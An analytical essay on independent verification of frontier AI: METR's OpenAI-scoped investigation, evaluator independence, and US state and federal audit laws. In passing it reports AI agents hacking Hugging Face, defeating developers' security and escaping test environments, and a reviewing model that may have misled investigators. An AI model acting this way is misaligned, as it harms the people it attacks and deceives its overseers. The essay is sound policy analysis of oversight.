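In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let outsiders investigate, on terms described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, joined them on contract. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave the team free credits for running its models, and they used about $400,000 worth.

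Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, connected the case to SB 813 four days before Newsom signed the bill. METR was not acting as an IVO, since California had not designated any. The case is still useful, because METR charged nothing and would easily have satisfied the rule against result-based fees. OpenAI's influence came from elsewhere:

- It limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of its own infrastructure. Its planned fixes were also out of scope.
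- It supplied the data. The team could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too.
- It could redact any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the engagement. It limited the public version to thirty verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning, whereas the team's private report had more than a hundred.

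The credits also raised a separate problem, because the team relied heavily on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read over a thousand very long records, and copies of that model had taken part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports their warning that this reliance could weaken the investigation.

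METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and the team worried that a harsh experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They write that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

On the LessWrong forum, commenters on the report *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* disagreed about how much this mattered. One wrote that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could withhold access and free credits next time. Another replied to similar criticism that OpenAI had twice invited the team back when its data proved inadequate. OpenAI also increased the team's limit on text-processing speed tenfold, and the published report describes its own weaknesses at length, which an evaluator anxious to please OpenAI would have reason to avoid. The findings seem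 credible within the scope that OpenAI allowed.

Some evaluators depend on developers less than others. In a reply under *Notes on axes of variation in third-party risk assessment*, someone from Redwood writes that the group doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers and could survive losing them. A firm that relied on assessment fees would have more reason to worry about losing those relationships.

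California's criteria might cover some of this, because an IVO should be free of the assessed company's control "in reaching conclusions". But they don't specify who sets the scope, provides the computing power or approves the published text. An IVO also doesn't have to publish its findings about a particular system. METR wants more than it got at OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the power to run the models involved and analyse training data.

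### Taking the choice away from the developer

The Center for Democracy and Technology lists eight conditions that outside assessment must meet to be effective. It warns that a badly designed system could miss the most consequential risks, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Lawmakers could apply these conditions to any scheme, whoever runs it and whether it is voluntary, like California's, or compulsory, but doing so wouldn't in itself change who hires the assessor.

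The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, oversee them, assign them to audits and help new ones enter the market. AI companies that opted in would pay fees into the system. The memo cites an article by Fathom as evidence of a growing consensus for independent testing, but it differs from Fathom's design on the central question of who picks the auditor, which Fathom leaves to the developer.

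Having a clearinghouse assign auditors directly addresses the race to the bottom. Auditors can't win clients by being lenient, and those who report bad news needn't fear that the developer will choose somebody else next time. California's agency does not assign auditors.

The clearinghouse's weak point is that companies opt in. A large developer that disliked its audits could leave and stop paying fees, so the commercial pressure might move from the auditors to the clearinghouse. Compulsory audits, as in Illinois, would stop developers from avoiding audits by leaving. But on their own they would give a reluctant developer even more reason to look for a lenient auditor, so they work better if someone other than the developer assigns the auditor.

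A clearinghouse would also increase dependence on government. In its memo, the Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and gives this as a reason for private auditors to do the testing under government oversight. But a clearinghouse under political pressure could steer difficult audits towards friendly firms, so it would need published rules for assigning work, perhaps with some random selection. It would also need to guarantee auditors access and limit what a developer may redact, because OpenAI could have set the same terms for an investigator it had not chosen.

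## What other states and Congress have done, and the move towards required checks

Fathom celebrated three firsts in 2026. It called Virginia the first state to advance the IVO framework through legislation, Connecticut the first to authorise and implement a pilot, and California the first with a state framework of its kind. The claims don't contradict each other, because the three laws do different things. Press releases and headlines about outside checks on AI tend to run together five kinds of measure:

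- a study, in which officials report on whether a scheme would work;
- a pilot, which runs a scheme for a limited time and then evaluates it;
- a designation scheme, under which the state recognises verifiers;
- a reward for developers that use a verifier, such as help in court;
- a duty to use one.

| Measure | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia SB 384 / HB 797 | Study | Signed April 2026 |
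| Connecticut HB 5222, section 47 | Pilot, with designation and a reward | Passed both chambers, May 2026 |
| Ohio HB 628 | Designation and a reward | Committee hearing in March 2026, no vote taken there |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Duty | Signed July 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Designation and a slight reward | Signed September 2026; criteria due 1 May 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | Register of auditors, close to designation | Signed September 2026 |
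| California Executive Order N-9-26 | Study of a duty; faster designation | Issued 18 September 2026 |
| California's November 2026 recommendations | Proposed duty | Not law |
| FRONTIER Act (Congress) | Designation | Introduced July 2026, since revised; not law |

### Virginia, Connecticut and Ohio

Virginia's SB 384 and its House companion HB 797, which Governor Abigail Spanberger signed in April 2026, direct the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate the development of a framework for IVOs. They don't create any IVOs, and the commission could conclude that the state doesn't need a framework. Fathom (2026) called the legislation "landmark" and took the votes, 84–14 and 40–0, as a sign of growing consensus that AI needs new institutions. The votes are weak evidence of that, since legislators risk little by voting for a study.

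Connecticut went further in May 2026, when its General Assembly passed HB 5222. Section 47 sets up a multi-year pilot. As Fathom describes it, the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs, which check AI models against standards for reducing risk and preventing harm. Companies choose whether to take part, and a company whose model passes gets a seal and "evidentiary support" in private civil lawsuits. Presumably the pilot gives it no help if the state itself sues. The University of Connecticut's Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy evaluates the pilot and recommends whether to make it permanent. An earlier bill with similar provisions, SB 5, had passed the Senate 32–4 and the House 131–17.

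Connecticut's pilot is closer to Fathom's own scheme than California's law is, because the state sets the safety goals and the verifiers work out how to test for them. But Fathom overstated Connecticut's progress when it announced, the day after the vote, that the state was the first to "fully authorize and implement" a pilot. The legislature had authorised one, but the department had not yet approved any verifiers.

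The evaluators will have difficulty telling whether verification prevents accidents. Companies that volunteer are probably more careful than companies that don't, so a low accident rate among verified products would not show that verification was the cause. With at most five verifiers, serious accidents may also be too rare to compare. They could still answer some smaller questions well, such as what a check costs, whether two verifiers reach the same conclusion about the same model, and whether companies sign up.

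The institute will also advise on reciprocity, under which Connecticut and other states would accept each other's verifications. This would support Fathom's argument that states can act without making companies follow fifty sets of rules. But states would also have to accept verifications from lenient verifiers that they had no say in approving.

Ohio's HB 628 offers developers the most. Lauren Wilson, a senior director at Fathom, presented it to a House committee in March 2026, according to Citizen Portal's *Fathom director Lauren Wilson urges voluntary independent verification for AI* (2026), an AI-written summary of the hearing. A developer that completed the process would get a rebuttable presumption in court, the device that California's lawmakers put into SB 813 in April 2025 and took out the following January. Wilson also mentioned presumptions of compliance and "opportunities to cure",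 which normally means a chance to fix a breach before facing a penalty. Those could help a developer against a regulator as well as against an injured customer. (The summary has the state licensing the AI systems, but it is probably the verifiers that Ohio would license.)

When asked whether IVOs were the only solution, Wilson said they were one of several tools and were most useful where a system could cause physical harm. She expected early demand to come from institutional buyers such as public school systems and health-care purchasers. If enough schools insisted on the mark, their suppliers would have little choice but to get verified, regardless of what the statute required. The committee did not vote at that hearing, which was the bill's second. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when Ohio's two-year session closes at the end of 2026.

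### Congress

In June 2026 a draft called the Great American AI Act circulated in Congress. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, followed in July. According to Fathom, the July bill would have the federal government license competing verification organisations without prescribing their methods, so they could keep improving them. Companies and verifiers would both be held to one public standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk".

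Somebody would have to decide what "adequate" means. Hadfield and Clark leave that to an expert panel in their bioweapons example. Without such a panel, the verifiers would set most of the standard themselves.

The government could revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". This goes beyond California's law, which lists only grounds related to the verifier's conduct. It is a good idea but will be hard to use, because catastrophes are rare. A verifier of frontier models might work for years before any result showed that its methods were bad, so the government would have to judge the verifier on near misses. Fathom wanted the bill to let the government push companies to close known gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

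Trahan has since revised the bill, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reported that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards. It would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Fathom had praised the July text for its single standard, so the revision seems to have weakened the part that gave verifiers something definite to check.

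The revised bill would not override stronger state laws, so a state that requires annual audits should be able to keep doing so. It's less clear what would happen to a state scheme that is merely different from the federal one, such as Connecticut's voluntary pilot.

Transformer also describes two rival proposals, neither of which is law, that rely more on government. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, a job that California has considered giving to private verifiers.

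### Illinois, and California's two September laws

In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent outside audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

Under a voluntary scheme, the companies most in need of checking can stay away, and lawmakers have to offer some reward to bring in the rest. Required audits reach careless companies too, and need no liability shield. But a test that measures the wrong thing does more harm when it is compulsory. Some buyers may trust a seal they shouldn't under a voluntary scheme, whereas under a compulsory one every developer has to pay for the flawed test and the state may believe it has dealt with the risk. A state that requires companies to hire an auditor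 also has to decide who qualifies as one, which a voluntary market can leave to its customers.

California began addressing that last problem before it required any checks. Newsom signed AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, on the same day as SB 813. It creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. These auditors check whether a system complies with state law, while IVOs under SB 813 assess how risky it is, including risks that no law yet mentions.

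Some coverage wrongly suggested that California's two laws require audits, as Illinois's act does. CBS News ran the headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, and StateScoop referred to California's "new audit requirements". SB 813 does not require any developer to be checked, and official descriptions of AB 1405 mention rules for auditors but no requirement that developers hire them. Two months later, when the governor's office published proposals for further laws, it listed mandatory third-party oversight as "new".

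### Executive Order N-9-26

On 18 September 2026, nine days after signing the two bills, California Governor Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26*. It cites apparent attempts to use AI products to make biological weapons, and AI agents that defeated their developers' security and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) notes that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier, including the "kill switch".

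The order moved the deadline for the IVO criteria from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027. It also set a deadline of 1 December 2027 for work under a section of the Government Code cited only by number. That work probably concerns AB 1405's registry, since the governor's office later said the order had fast-tracked both laws.

It also told the Government Operations Agency to report by 16 November on whether four changes to state law were technically feasible and likely to work:

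- Large frontier developers would have to keep designated IVOs on site in their laboratories, to carry out periodic audits and evaluations.
- The safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must already file would need independent verification.
- Frontier models would need a kill switch, and an IVO would check on an ongoing basis that it worked.
- The incidents that companies must report would include a range of cases in which they lose control of a model.

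None of this required developers to do anything. The order directs state agencies, and the changes it asks about are amendments that the legislature would have to pass.

The item on filings shows that the step from voluntary to required checks could be short. Developers already make those filings under SB 53, a 2025 California law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, explains the thinking behind that law: companies are trusted to design their own safety practices, but they must disclose the evidence, and government bodies have the power to verify their claims. SB 813 will provide organisations able to check the filings, and a fairly short amendment could link the two laws. New York and Illinois have frameworks similar to SB 53, so they have the documents as well.

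The order's wording was flawed, though, because the verification would have followed standards "determined to be adequate by an independent verification organization". A verifier would then have judged both the standard and the company's compliance with it, jobs that Fathom's model is supposed to keep separate.

### The November recommendations

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November and corrected this. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the state, not companies, should set baseline standards. Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, and have verified protocols for containing a dangerous model. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

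Continuous checking partly answers a doubt raised in 2025 about SB 813, which was whether a certification could keep up with a changing system. A verifier that sees a model during training can also catch a problem before release, when it is presumably easier to fix. Some of the recent incidents involved models escaping from test environments, and a certificate issued at launch would have come too late for those.

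The report also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, called this a ban when he praised the report, in a comment reprinted in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). The official summary mentions only a power to cap, which may never be used, whereas a ban would bind companies at once.

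It is also unclear who would have to comply. The governor's release refers to standards for "all AI companies". AVERI, the audit institute that Fathom helps to fund, welcomed a narrower provision under which heavy spending on AI research would be enough to make a company a "large frontier developer", whatever its revenue. This test is sensible because a company can train a dangerous model before it has sold anything. The provision also suggests that the heaviest duties would fall on a few firms. AVERI adds that the IVOs' first priority should be to monitor steps towards recursive self-improvement, which would require them to watch how a company does its research as well as what it releases.

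Bullock notes that the report leaves the legislature to decide who pays IVOs and who selects them. He finds this encouraging, but a duty to hire a verifier makes both questions more pressing.

### Fathom's change of position, and the objections

Fathom used to present voluntary participation as a virtue, as in its open letter of April 2025. Its 2026 article on independent verification going mainstream still described a system that companies could opt into. In November, Freedman commented on the governor's page that Fathom was eager to see states and the federal government "mandate that IVOs measure and address risk" and would push them to do so. He called the recommendations a "full-throated endorsement" of IVOs and said the time for navel-gazing was over.

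Freedman said the need was urgent because capabilities were advancing rapidly, but he didn't say why he had given up on voluntary checks. Two plausible reasons are the summer's incidents and the loss of the liability shield, which had left Fathom's model with little to offer a company that didn't want to be checked.

Fathom (2026) announced that the state's report reflected its own recommendations. That is fair regarding IVOs, but on whether verification should be mandatory, the report is closer to the original model of Hadfield, who advised on the report. Fathom had dropped the requirement from that model but has now returned to it.

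The governor's collection of comments contains only praise, so objections to required checks have to be found elsewhere. In October, Khari Johnson of CalMatters reported conflicts of interest among evaluators and the difficulty of auditing a general-purpose technology. The Center for Democracy and Technology adds that it's hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system in different settings, and that there is little agreement among experts about which risks matter most. Requiring companies by law to take a test doesn't ensure that the test is good. In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators.

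Singer and colleagues warn that lawmakers who act too early may lock in policies that don't work, but that waiting leaves the public exposed. The report treats SB 53's disclosures as a way to gather evidence first, but accepts that California will need a stronger system of evaluation. The report has some links to the dispute. Fathom has funded Carnegie's AI programme, and Dean Ball, who sat on the report's advisory group, has since moved to OpenAI.

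Timing is the most practical difficulty. AVERI urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly with the legislature from January 2027 to put independent verification and shutdown powers into law. The criteria for choosing IVOs aren't due until May, and the state can designate them only after that. If a duty took effect before then, developers would have to hire verifiers that the state had not yet approved. Hadfield and Clark avoid this by having the government announce the start date in advance, to give verifiers time to set up and qualify. California could do the same, but the most capable models would have no required checks in the meantime.
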